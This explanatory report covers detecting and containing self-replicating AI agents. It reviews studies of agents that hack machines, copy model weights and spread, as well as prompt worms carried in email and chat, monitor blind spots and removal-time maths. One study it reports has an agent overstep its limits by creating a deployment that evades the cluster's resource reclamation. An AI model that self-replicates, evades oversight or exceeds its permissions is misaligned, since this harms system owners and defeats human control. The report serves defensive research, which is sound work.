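# Containing a self-replicating AI agent when detection depends on automated tools

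## What a self-replicating AI agent is and what containing one involves

A self-replicating AI agent is an AI system that installs working copies of itself on other machines without a person's help. Computer worms have copied themselves since the 1980s, but a worm carries a fixed program, while an AI agent can work out a new way into each machine it encounters. Such agents were hypothetical for years, but in 2026 researchers built working ones inside closed laboratory networks. Containing an agent means stopping it from spreading further and doing more harm, which requires detecting it first. Large networks rely on automated tools for detection because no staff could read everything the machines record, and a growing share of those tools are also AI models.

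### Models, agents, worms and botnets

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers that set the strength of the connections between its internal nodes. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone who has the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model, which is called inference. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of releasing a model. A developer can publish the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model), or keep them on its own servers and let customers send requests through a programming interface, or API. A company can refuse an API request at any time, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

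A model alone only produces output. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software, often called a harness, that carries out the commands the model writes, opens files or web pages for it, and feeds the results back so that it can choose a next step. The harness and the model can run on separate machines, for example the harness on an office laptop and the model in a data centre in another country. This separation affects much of what stopping an agent involves.

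A worm is harmful software that spreads across a network by copying itself from machine to machine. WannaCry, the best-known recent example, encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. A botnet is a group of machines that an intruder has taken over and controls together, for instance to flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. The machines receive their orders through a channel called command and control, traditionally a server that the operator runs. A worm can build a botnet, but a worm needs no operator once it is released, and a botnet can also grow by other means, such as infected email attachments.

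### Three things called self-replicating AI

Researchers disagree about what counts as a self-replicating AI agent. It seems best to include any AI agent that sets up working copies of itself on other machines without human help, and to distinguish agents by where the model runs. A weight-carrying agent brings or downloads its own weights, while a hosted-model agent uses a model on a company's servers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, which requires the agent to deploy a complete replica on other machines, including the weights, application code and supporting software. That definition excludes hosted-model agents, however many instances they start, though a defender facing a thousand such instances would have much the same work to do. Self-replicating prompts go by similar names but don't set up new agents.

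| | What spreads | What a copy needs | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-carrying agent | Weights, harness and supporting software | A machine able to run the model, or a link to another infected machine that can | The owner or host of each machine, machine by machine |
| Hosted-model agent | Harness, instructions and a key to the model provider's API | Almost any connected machine, plus a working account | The model's provider, for every copy on that account at once; also each machine's owner |
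| Self-replicating prompt | A passage of text | Somebody else's agent that reads the text and follows it | That agent's owner, or whoever runs the software or chat channel that carries the text |

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a weight-carrying agent and released it on an isolated test network. When it took over a machine with a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs models quickly, it installed an open-weight model there. Weaker captured devices sent their queries to that machine. Because the reasoning was spread over many infected machines, removing any single one would not halt the agent, and no AI company could stop it by closing an account. However, a captured device with no model of its own can do little once defenders seize the machine that answers its queries, at least until it finds another.

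*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) points out that the weights can travel with the agent or be downloaded from a public site. Either way, they are part of what the malware has to deliver. A model with nine billion weights, the size of one that Zhou and Freeman tested, takes up 18 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and 4.5 gigabytes at half a byte, whereas the WannaCry worm was a few megabytes. A transfer a thousand times larger than WannaCry might reveal the copy on a quiet home connection, but it might look routine in a data centre where people move models all day.

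An agent that uses a hosted model can replicate without copying the model's weights. The model's provider can cancel the agent's API key, which immediately stops every copy using that key from reasoning. Nobody has this power over an agent that carries its own weights. But cancelling the key contains the agent only if the provider can distinguish the hostile account from those of ordinary customers and the agent has no other account to use. Both conditions would be hard to meet if the agent had keys stolen from a dozen innocent customers.

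A self-replicating prompt runs on its victims' own agents and models. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, demonstrated one against OpenClaw, open-source software for running a personal agent on one's own computer. A hostile message led an agent to write a passage into its own configuration file, which it reloaded at every start. The passage directed the agent to send the same text to other agents it met in shared chats. The attacker needed no weights, no login and no access to a server. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) traces the idea back to Morris II, which spread between AI email assistants, and to Prompt Infection, which spread among agents exchanging messages within one system. Models reword the text as they pass it on, and Zhang and colleagues found that these changes limited how far the infection spread. They also found that OpenClaw's own sandbox, a setting that isolates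 the agent from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely. None of the deployments they surveyed had switched on the controls that would break the cycle.

### Two hard cases

An agent may copy itself because its job calls for it. Liu and colleagues put agents in charge of a service on a cluster of machines and told them to keep it available. An automated process then kept shrinking the service to reclaim computing resources. In one run, the agent first raised the number of copies in the existing deployment. When it saw that the count was still falling, it used the same software to create a separate deployment that the automated process could not reach.

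That agent replicated itself, since a person set the goal but nobody helped with the copying. It is less clear whether the copies were unwelcome, because that depends on what the agent was permitted to do. Its written task called for "appropriate measures" to keep the service running, and the second deployment did that by defeating the cluster's own process for taking resources back. There was little to contain because an administrator could delete every copy from one console. A full response would have been needed if the agent had started copies on machines outside that administrator's control. Detecting this kind of replication is difficult because the agent used the same commands that a human operator uses to expand a busy service, and copying alone doesn't show that an agent is hostile.

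A botnet whose human operator has a model write the code is a case of what Liu and colleagues call "uplift", where AI helps a human attacker, rather than "autonomy", where AI is the main operator of the attack. Guan and colleagues draw a distinction that helps more with containment. A traditional worm runs on encoded logic, which is a set of attack steps fixed in advance. Their agent runs on generated logic, meaning it writes the steps for each target on the spot and revises them when they fail. If the botnet's infected machines hold only the finished program, its logic is encoded, even though a model wrote the code. Patching the flaws it exploits will then stop its spread, and seizing its command server will affect every infected machine.

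So the botnet is not a replicating agent. If the operator had the model rewrite the program every morning, the botnet would be harder to recognise but still not a replicating agent. It would become one if the infected machines queried a model themselves and used the answers to choose targets and install further copies. A rough test is whether the software could still devise new ways to spread if the operator were arrested and the operator's own computers were switched off. An ordinary botnet might keep spreading, but only by the methods already in its code.

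### The stages of a response

Many security teams start from guidance published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) says that incidents are now frequent and that recovery often takes weeks or months. In an earlier version, NIST presented incident response as a loop and assumed that incidents were rare and that teams dealt with most of them in a day or two. For an agent that spreads while people are still discussing it, six stages are worth keeping separate: detect, triage, attribute, decide, act, and check that nothing remains.

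Suppose a university's servers start running an agent that nobody there installed. Detection happens when a tool or a person flags something out of place. The alert joins a queue with hundreds of others, and triage sorts the queue so that people see only the alerts worth their time. NIST advises a quick first review to confirm that an incident has happened, followed by an estimate of how severe and urgent it is.

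Attributing the activity means finding out which program, account and operator are behind it. The university first needs to know where the agent's model runs, because that determines whether calling an AI company would help or whether the university's engineers must go from machine to machine. Identifying the culprit can usually wait. Someone with the authority must then decide how to respond. NIST notes a standing conflict between restoring service quickly and leaving the intruder alone for a while to learn more about it. Waiting gives a replicating agent time to make more copies.

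Acting covers disconnecting machines, cancelling passwords and keys, blocking addresses and closing accounts. Tired teams skimp on the last stage. NIST recommends looking for traces on both the machines known to be affected and other likely targets, and warns that a superficial search can let an incident "continue indefinitely on other targets". In practice the stages overlap, with one team cleaning a server while another is still finding more affected machines.

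### Containment, eradication and preventing escape

If the agent holds 400 of the university's machines and engineers cut every route by which it could reach another or do damage outside, they have contained it, even though the 400 copies remain. Eradication means removing all of them, along with every means by which one could return, such as a stolen password, a scheduled task, or a spare copy of the harness in a backup. For example, restarting an agent infected with the AgentWorm text would restore the infection, since the agent loads the hostile passage each time it starts. Cancelling a hosted-model agent's key likewise leaves the harness on disk, where it can run again with a new key.

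A defender may contain a self-replicating agent long before eradicating it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a widely distributed worm of the kind Guan and colleagues built may keep running after defenders have removed the original attacker or the service it started from. Dividing the network into closed segments, revoking credentials, isolating machines and patching them would still break its routes of spread. A defender can therefore reasonably aim for containment first. Both goals are hard to confirm. A week without new infections may mean that the spread has stopped, or that it has moved to machines nobody is monitoring, and confirming eradication requires evidence that no copy remains anywhere.

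Preventing escape comes before both containment and eradication. *RepliBench*, a set of tests for AI agents from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, deploying onto new machines, obtaining the money or computing power to run there, and persisting without coming back under human control. A laboratory tries to block the first ability when it guards its weights against theft, including theft by the model itself. Containment mainly targets deployment and access to resources, while eradication has to overcome persistence. An open-weight model can simply be downloaded, so its developer has no escape left to prevent, and an agent that uses a hosted model can replicate without obtaining the weights. Eradicating every copy of an agent also doesn't remove published weights, which somebody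 could use to build another.

### Three kinds of automated detection

All automated detection works on telemetry, the records that machines and networks keep of what runs on them and what they send. NIST expects there to be more telemetry than people can read, and tells organisations to rely on technical tools to filter it to an amount people can review.

The oldest such tools apply fixed rules and signatures. A signature is a known mark of something hostile, such as the digital fingerprint of a malicious file or the address of a criminal's server, and the tool raises an alert when it finds one. Rules are fast and take little computing power, and an engineer can read one and see exactly what it covers, but they detect only what somebody has already described. Guan and colleagues' agent composes new attacks for each target, which leaves less for a signature to match, although signatures could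 still match parts that recur from copy to copy, such as the harness or an unaltered weights file.

Statistical anomaly detection needs no description of the attack. The tool records what is normal for a machine and flags departures from it. If a server makes 200 outgoing connections in an average hour, with a standard deviation of 20, the tool might raise an alert above 260. If the traffic followed a bell curve, a harmless server would cross that line in about 0.135 per cent of hours. Across 10,000 servers, that would produce about 320 false alarms a day, and real traffic is more erratic than a bell curve. The tool also reports only that something is unusual. Anomalies may have benign or malicious causes, as NIST notes, and someone has to find out which.

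An AI monitor is a language model or other learned system that reads telemetry and judges whether the activity is hostile. It overlaps with older tools, since antivirus products have long included small learned classifiers that label files as malicious. But a language model can take in far more context, including a sequence of commands, the ticket requesting the work, and the usual activity of the account that did it. Anyone would need that sort of context to tell Liu and colleagues' overzealous service agent from an authorised expansion.

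Every large network already depends on automated rules and anomaly detection. If an AI monitor only adds to what those tools and human analysts would find, its mistakes result in some extra alerts or fewer additional detections. The monitor becomes indispensable when the other methods would miss some hostile copies or find them too late to stop the spread. Any of those copies that the monitor also misses will keep replicating. An engineer can read a set of rules and list what they don't cover, but nobody can yet do this for a language model.

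## How fast replicating agents spread and how fast defenders must respond

A monitor that finds each copy a week after it appears may still help against an agent that spreads slowly, but it is nearly useless against one whose copies double every hour. Before 2026, researchers had little data on replication speed, because the agents they tested could do only parts of the replication process or started with access to the target machine. The few measurements now available, all from test networks, range from under an hour to several days for each new copy. They are enough to estimate roughly how quickly defenders must find and remove each copy to keep the total from growing.

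### How often an agent completes a copy

In 2025 the strongest models could do many of the steps of replication separately. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on their RepliBench benchmark, which has 86 tasks in 20 groups. They judged that none was a credible replication threat, but that the models were improving rapidly. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success within ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups. RepliBench scored each skill separately, so it did not show whether a model could combine them.

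A year later, some models could hack another machine and set up a working model on it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports more than a thousand trials run at Palisade Research, an AI safety group. In the standard trial, an agent had to break into a second machine through a deliberately flawed web application, collect the login details it needed, copy a model and its supporting software across, and get the new copy to answer a query. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on one data-centre graphics processor, finished 16 of 48 trials. Claude Opus 4.6 finished 29 of 36, but it had no access to its own weights, so it installed an open-weight model instead. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, finished 2 of 36.

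These figures leave out trials in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 trials, so its success rate falls from 33 per cent to 15 per cent when refusals are included. But an attacker can choose a model that rarely refuses, and one of the open-weight models in the study never refused.

Air and colleagues also let copies attack further machines. With a larger open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate was 19 per cent on the first machine, 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. Each machine had a different flaw, so harder targets may explain the decline as much as weaker copies do.

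Even an agent that usually fails can spread if its copies get enough tries. Guan and colleagues released their agent 15 times, for seven days each, on a network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. On average it identified 31.3 flaws, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and set up running copies on 20.4 of them, about 62 per cent of the network. Only 44 per cent of individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and faulty attack code caused about two-thirds of the failures. But other copies returned to the same machines and tried again from scratch. Because the agent sometimes rewrote its own code, the researchers probed each machine directly, as well as using the agent's logs, to confirm that a copy was running.

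Once it controlled a machine, the agent installed itself 88 per cent of the time, using installation tools that the researchers had written for it. It also exploited flaws that became public after its model's training ended. Given the published descriptions, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts across three machines with such flaws. Patching old flaws would therefore slow it less than it would slow a traditional worm.

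Zhou and Freeman tested whether smaller models on cheaper hardware could do the same. They set up eight cloud machines to behave like Android devices and placed an agent on one of them. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. No other open-weight model they tested completed the whole cycle, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Small models made mistakes when they combined steps, but they could do many of the steps individually. One with nine billion weights, for example, got a model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware.

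Small models also did better when they left notes for later copies. Their success rate at the setup task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate.

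### How long each new copy takes

Air and colleagues recorded the fastest copying. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, started Qwen3.6-27B on one with a single prompt, and left it alone. The model copied itself to the other three in turn in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. Each copy attacked only one further machine, so the number of copies rose by one at a time. The researchers also made the next target appear under the same name at every step, so the agent spent little time searching for targets.

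Guan and colleagues' agent had to search, and it took about five days to reach half of its network. They attribute the slow pace to the hundreds of model calls each target required. Worms that replay a fixed attack need no such calls and spread far faster.

The number of machines the agent had taken over also grew roughly linearly at first, by about three a day, rather than doubling at regular intervals. Growth later slowed as the agent reached the machines that were hardest to take over. The small size of the network may partly explain this. Each copy reserved a target so that no other copy would attack it, and with only 33 machines, additional copies would soon have had few easy targets left. On a network of a million machines, easy targets would run out much later, and growth might look more like doubling.

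The agent grew from one machine to half the network in five days, which is about four doublings, or one every 30 hours on average. Growth then slowed. At the same rate, the agent would have filled the whole network early on the seventh day, but it held about 20 machines at the end of that day.

Cheap devices would be slower still. Zhou and Freeman split a version of Google's Gemma 4 model, with 26 billion weights, across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second, or about 34,000 a day. If an attack took 300 model calls of 500 tokens each, one attempt would take about four and a half days and might fail. This fits with Zhou and Freeman's estimate that such an agent would double in days. No single box had enough memory for the model, so a second complete copy would need about 15 more boxes. Until then, newly captured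 devices could send their queries to the old ones.

Self-replicating prompts need no installation, and how fast they spread depends on how often agents exchange messages. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its automated system for attacking its own models, had found such prompts (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). GPT-Red found them in June, during training meant to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to attack, according to a Chinese trade report (CBINEWS, 2026, *AI版蠕虫攻击现身*). In the simplest case, an email contained hidden instructions to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message, so the reply carried the instructions onward. Other examples copied themselves into files or Slack messages. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools and no sign of a real attack.

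In a hypothetical example, an infected assistant sends 20 messages a day. One in ten reaches an agent that could catch the infection, and one in ten of those agents obeys the message, so each infected assistant infects 0.2 others a day. The number of infections then doubles every three and a half days. If each assistant sends 200 messages a day instead, the number doubles about every eight hours.

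### How easy the targets were

Nobody was defending the machines in these experiments. Air and colleagues gave each target one easy flaw and no defensive layers. Guan and colleagues installed no antivirus software or active firewalls, gave every machine at least one flaw, and let every machine reach every other, whereas many companies divide their networks. In comments on the Palisade study reprinted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, offensive security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He thought even a medium level of monitoring in a real company could make the outcome look far less scary.

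Zhou and Freeman's test drew harsher criticism from Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, who objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the researchers explicitly told them to spread, and that the target devices required no login. The instruction matters for whether an agent would spread unprompted, but it has little bearing on how fast a determined attacker's agent could spread. The missing login does affect speed, and Zhou and Freeman treat their success rate as an upper bound for that reason.

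The model that directed the copying ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small to run it. A defender who found that server could have stopped the spread by disconnecting it. The test therefore supports the claim that a capable model can direct copying across such devices, but it doesn't show that the devices could sustain the copying on their own.

Guan and colleagues' times have a similar weakness. They had only 30 graphics processors for all their experiments, so in the main runs every copy sent its queries to a shared pool. This avoided the delays that would occur if a single captured machine had to answer every copy, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have made the spread look faster than it would be. In a separate test with real processors attached to the targets, the agent set up its own model and a running copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

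Other features of the experiments made the agents slower or easier to catch than they could be. Guan and colleagues used an unmodified model from 2025 and deliberately did not have the agent try to hide. It contacted its other copies through unusual network ports and reused the same stolen passwords from machine to machine, both of which ordinary monitoring tools could look for. A criminal would have no reason to leave such traces. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said they worried more about criminals using agents than about an AI getting out of control by itself. Which of these starts the process makes little difference to how fast the agents spread.

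### How quickly defenders must remove copies

Suppose each copy sets up an average of *b* new copies a day, and defenders take an average of *D* days to find and remove a copy. If nobody removes any copies, their number grows by a factor of e^(*bt*) in *t* days and doubles every ln 2 / *b* days (about 0.693 / *b*).

If each copy of the agent makes *b* new copies a day and lasts *D* days on average, it produces *b* × *D* copies. The agent keeps spreading if this product, which epidemiologists call the reproduction number when they study diseases, is above one, and dies out if it is below one. Defenders can therefore stop the spread by removing copies in less than 1/*b* days on average.

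For an agent that doubles every three days, *b* is 0.693 / 3 = 0.231 per day, and 1/*b* is 4.3 days. Defenders must find and remove copies, on average, less than 4.3 days after they start running. The limit is always about 1.44 times the doubling time.

A team that only just meets the limit will take a long time to clear an outbreak. If each copy has the same chance of removal every day and survives three days on average, the number of copies halves about every 6.8 days, so an outbreak of 1,000 copies would take roughly 67 days to shrink to one. If copies survive six days on average, their number keeps growing but doubles about every 11 days instead of every three.

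How fast the agent spreads depends on the mean lifetime of its copies, and a few slow removals can raise that mean a great deal. Suppose a company removes 95 per cent of copies after one day, but the other 5 per cent survive on forgotten machines for 90 days. The median lifetime is one day, but the mean is 5.45 days, and the agent keeps spreading.

### When monitors never find some copies

Suppose the monitors never find a share *q* of the copies, while defenders remove all the others the moment they appear. Only the hidden copies last long enough to reproduce. Each sets up *b* new copies a day, and a share *q* of those is also hidden, so the hidden population grows at the rate *bq*.

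If an agent's copies double every three days without monitoring, monitors with a blind spot of 10 per cent reduce the growth rate from 0.231 to 0.0231 per day. The agent continues to spread, but its copies take 30 days to double.

| Share of copies never found | Doubling time | Hidden copies after a year, starting from one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 days | 2 |
| 5% | 60 days | 68 |
| 10% | 30 days | 4,600 |
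| 20% | 15 days | 21 million |

The last figure is far more than most kinds of target could supply, so in practice the agent would run out of machines first. But the table shows that a modest improvement in the monitors, reducing the blind spot from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, cuts the number of hidden copies after a year from thousands to dozens.

The 30-day doubling time with a 10 per cent blind spot assumes that defenders instantly remove every copy they can find, which is optimistic. If removal takes two days on average, those copies reproduce in the meantime and some of their offspring land in the blind spot. This shortens the doubling time to about 18 days.

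A second method of removing hidden copies can help a good deal, even if it is slow. If defenders remove visible copies at once, spread stops as long as the second method removes hidden ones within an average of less than 1/(*bq*) days. For a 10 per cent blind spot, the limit is 43 days. A company that rebuilt every machine from a saved image once a month would meet this limit without detecting any hidden copies, provided the images were clean and the agent couldn't return. A second AI monitor would help only if it caught copies that the existing monitors missed, which is far from certain.

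The calculation also assumes that each new copy has the same chance of being hidden, whichever copy made it, which may be too optimistic. If copies are hidden because they run on unmonitored devices, such as TV boxes, and they mostly infect other TV boxes, nearly all of their offspring will be hidden too. The same applies if an agent finds a disguise that works and passes it on. In the extreme case, the hidden copies keep doubling every three days even if defenders remove all the others.

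### What the calculation leaves out

This calculation uses a constant growth rate *b*, but the experiments give little support for that. Guan and colleagues saw roughly linear growth that then slowed, so a rate based on the first two or three days would have predicted too many copies by the end of the week. Zhou and Freeman's notes suggest that replication might instead speed up for a while if copies learn from their predecessors.

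The calculation also leaves out reinfection. Guan and colleagues point out that surviving copies can retake a cleaned machine unless defenders also close the way in.

An outbreak with only a few copies can die out by chance even when the average rates predict growth, because defenders may happen to remove the copies before they reproduce. If replication and removal happen at random times, the number of copies would double every three days without removals, and defenders take six days on average to remove a copy, then an outbreak that starts with one copy has about a 72 per cent chance of dying out. An outbreak that starts with ten copies has about a 4 per cent chance. The end of a small outbreak is therefore weak evidence that the defences work.

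The calculation's most serious omission for human defenders is probably their limited capacity. It treats the average removal time as fixed, but people can clean only so many machines a day. Suppose a team can remove 20 copies a day, and the agent doubles every three days. At 87 copies, the agent adds about 20 a day, and the team can just keep the total from growing. Above that number, the team falls further behind every day. An agent that starts from one copy reaches 87 after about 19 days, so a team that first notices it on day 25 is too late to contain it by cleaning machines one at a time.

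### Code Red, Slammer and the limits of human reaction

Computer worms showed the limits of human response long before AI agents existed. On 19 July 2001, Code Red infected 359,000 web servers in less than 14 hours, doubling about every 37 minutes early in the outbreak. Slammer, in January 2003, doubled every 8.5 seconds. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it reached more than 90 per cent of the machines it could infect within ten minutes, too little time for people to read an alert and call a colleague before most of the spread was over.

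Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, simulated how quickly defenders would need to react to a worm like Code Red to keep it below 1 per cent of vulnerable machines after 24 hours. They assumed 360,000 vulnerable machines and had each infected machine probe ten random internet addresses per second. If defenders blocked the addresses of infected machines, they had to block each one within 20 minutes of its infection. If they instead blocked the worm's code everywhere as soon as they had a signature for it, they had about two hours.

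The worm chose its targets at random from about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so each probe had roughly a one in 12,000 chance of reaching a vulnerable machine. At ten probes a second, an infected machine would find a new victim about every 20 minutes. This interval is 1/*b*, and it agrees with the removal threshold.

Using a signature gives defenders more time than blocking addresses because one signature stops every copy of the worm, while address blocking requires catching each newly infected machine separately. With a signature, defenders only have to act before the worm has spread too far. Both results assumed that every network on the internet took part, which has never been realistic. Moore, Shannon and colleagues concluded that the defences of 2003 fell well short of what was needed.

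Defenders may not get the longer response time against AI agents, because no single signature may block every attack the agents write. Defenders would then have to find copies one at a time, unless the agent uses a hosted model and the provider can cancel its key. If the number of copies doubled every three days, one copy would become about a thousand in 30 days. A provider that took a month to find the account could still stop all of them by cancelling the key, as long as the agent had no other account.

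An agent that carries its own model weights is unlikely to spread as fast as the Slammer worm. Slammer fitted in a single network packet of about 400 bytes, whereas even a compact 4.5-gigabyte weights file takes six minutes to transfer over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Copies that use a model hosted elsewhere carry much less and could spread faster, but must still wait for the model to generate each attack.

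### When people are fast enough

The removal threshold can be compared with each of these speeds. The figure for Air and colleagues' agent is hypothetical, because each of their copies attacked only one machine. It would hold if every copy kept attacking equally easy targets, each attempt took 54 minutes, and one in three succeeded, as in Qwen3.6-27B's standard trials.

| Case | Doubling time | Spread stops if mean removal time is below |
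|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Air and colleagues' agent, if every copy kept attacking | 1.9 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Guan and colleagues' agent, average up to half the network | 30 hours | 43 hours |
| An agent on cheap devices, at an assumed three days | 3 days | 4.3 days |

People can keep up with an agent that doubles every few days if something alerts them while there are still dozens of copies rather than thousands. They have time to meet, investigate, decide whether to disconnect a machine or watch it for a while, and correct a mistake if they make one.

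At a doubling time of about a day, people can still handle the response, but office hours are no longer enough. A company whose staff go home at five on Friday and return at nine on Monday leaves an agent alone for 64 hours. At the average pace in Guan and colleagues' study, ten copies would become about 45 in that time, compared with 18 at a three-day doubling time.

If the agent doubles every two hours, a mean removal time of 2.7 hours gives a person on call enough time to respond if they can isolate a machine without asking anyone else, but not if alerts wait in a queue or a committee has to decide. Since the mean includes copies that appear overnight, software would probably have to disconnect machines before anyone investigates. If the agent doubles in less than an hour, people can set the rules in advance and repair the damage, but they can't decide case by case. The Mirai botnet of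 2016, which ran on simple home devices, came close to that speed. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) found that it doubled about every 75 minutes at first.

A few experiments with soft targets suggest that most of the agents measured so far spread slowly enough for people to handle. But people can't respond until something alerts them, and that delay uses up part of the time available. If an agent doubles every three days, defenders have an average of 4.3 days to detect and remove each copy. If the monitors take three days to notice it, staff have only 1.3 days left to respond. Guan and colleagues expect the available time to shrink as models and hardware improve. If the agent's speed is limited by waiting for the model, a model that answers ten times as fast would cut the 4.3 days to about ten hours, which is shorter than the gap between one working day and the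 next.

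## What stopped Conficker, Mirai and Emotet, and what did not

Defenders have rarely stopped a large outbreak by cleaning machines one at a time. They have had more success at chokepoints, such as a botnet's command server, where one action affects many copies at once. Conficker, Mirai and Emotet are the best documented cases, and none ended cleanly. Defenders used the same methods against two later outbreaks, one on cheap television boxes and one in a software registry, and again left many copies behind.

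### Conficker and its daily list of domain names

Conficker was a worm that attacked a flaw in Windows. Microsoft released a patch on 23 October 2008, and the worm appeared four weeks later. In January 2009 about a third of Windows machines still lacked the patch.

Automated sensors picked up Conficker within hours. Companies' honeypots, which are machines set out to be attacked so that researchers can study what arrives, collected large numbers of samples. SRI International, a research institute, also ran a network telescope, which records traffic sent to a large block of internet addresses. *Conficker Working Group* (2011), the Rendon Group's study for the US Department of Homeland Security, gives the telescope's figures. For most of 20 November, about 3,000 infected machines an hour tried to get in, barely more than the usual traffic from older worms. The number began to rise at six in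 the evening and doubled about every three hours, reaching 115,000 an hour by nine the next morning.

Conficker's author controlled the infected machines through domain names. Each copy generated a list of 250 random-looking names every day and tried to fetch new instructions from them. The author had to register only one of the names to reach the machines, while anyone trying to stop this had to block all 250 every day. But every copy computed the same list, so researchers who reverse-engineered the program could compute it too, days or months ahead. They registered the names first and pointed them at their own servers, a technique called sinkholing. The infected machines still connect, but to a server that records their addresses and sends no instructions.

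The defenders could use the sinkhole to count the infected machines, but not to remove the worm. The worm's author had used encryption to stop anyone who registered a domain name from taking over the botnet.

At first, nobody was in charge of the response, and individual researchers bought domain names by hand. In late December 2008, SRI estimated that the worm was already on at least a million computers. The first mailing list for a joint effort dates from 28 January 2009, 68 days after the worm's release. The group, later called the Conficker Working Group, consisted of volunteers from Microsoft, antivirus companies, universities and the companies that run domains such as .com and .org. ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's names, agreed for the first time to waive its registration fees for a security emergency. Fees had been an obstacle a few months earlier, when the security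 company FireEye, working with Microsoft, Verisign and others, tried the same method against Srizbi, a spam botnet. They kept the operators out for about two weeks, but FireEye could not afford to continue and the operators regained control.

The group made very few mistakes, but even one missed domain name could let Conficker's author update infected machines. The group had to block 250 names a day, or about 12,000 between its public launch on 12 February and the end of March. It missed two, on 10 and 17 March, a success rate above 99.98 per cent. The author used those two names to move more machines to a new version, Conficker C, which eventually ran on nearly a million computers.

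Conficker C generated 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 top-level domains, most of which belonged to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to prepare. SRI published a first analysis of the program by 8 March, and several of the group's members told the Rendon Group that a six-month analysis would have come far too late. ICANN then contacted the national registries. Some replied that they needed a court order or that national law forbade what the group was asking. Most cooperated, and on 1 April, when the new lists took effect, the group blocked every name.

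However, Conficker's author had also given version C a way to pass updates directly from one infected machine to another. The author's last known action came about a week later, when they used this feature to install spam software and a fake antivirus program. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people paid for the fake program. The group had kept the author from controlling millions of machines that ran older versions, which its members considered their main success.

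### The machines that stayed infected

Sinkholing cut Conficker's author off from the infected machines but didn't stop the worm from copying itself. In May 2009 the security company Symantec estimated that Conficker was still infecting 50,000 machines a day, some of them for the second time. In most countries the number of infections didn't peak until around the end of 2010.

Asghari and colleagues used the sinkhole's logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to measure how fast people cleaned up infected machines. A sinkhole records internet addresses, and many providers give a customer a new address every day, so the logs for 2009 contain 223 million addresses for a botnet of perhaps ten million machines. A weekly count would have made Germany, where addresses typically changed every 24 hours, look far worse than the Netherlands, where a household could keep the same address for months.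 The researchers instead used the average number of addresses per hour, which is too low as a total but allows fair comparisons over time.

In the median country, the number of machines infected with Conficker fell by 37 per cent a year. At that pace it halves about every 18 months, and a million infections would take roughly 30 years to shrink to one. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. In many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, so people with infected machines were less likely than average to replace them.

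Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to warn people with infected machines and help them clean up. The researchers found no sign that Conficker declined faster in those countries. Internet providers may have ignored the warnings because the botnet was no longer under anyone's control. Two North American providers that did pass warnings on told the researchers that some customers repeatedly ignored them and others were soon reinfected. Most of the variation in how badly countries were hit was associated with how developed their digital infrastructure and skills were and how much unlicensed software people used. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often switch off automatic updates.

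### Mirai, whose author gave the code away

Mirai infected routers, cameras and video recorders by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* traces its start to a single IP address on 1 August 2016. Mirai infected more than 11,000 devices in the first ten minutes and 64,500 in the first 20 hours.

A programming accident made Mirai easy to recognise. Each of its probes carried a number that should have been random but always equalled the target's address. Researchers monitoring 4.7 million addresses with a network telescope counted 116 billion such packets, when chance alone would have produced about 86. But they reconstructed the outbreak afterwards. The first public reports date from 31 August, a month after it began, and few people paid attention until Mirai's operators knocked large websites offline in mid-September.

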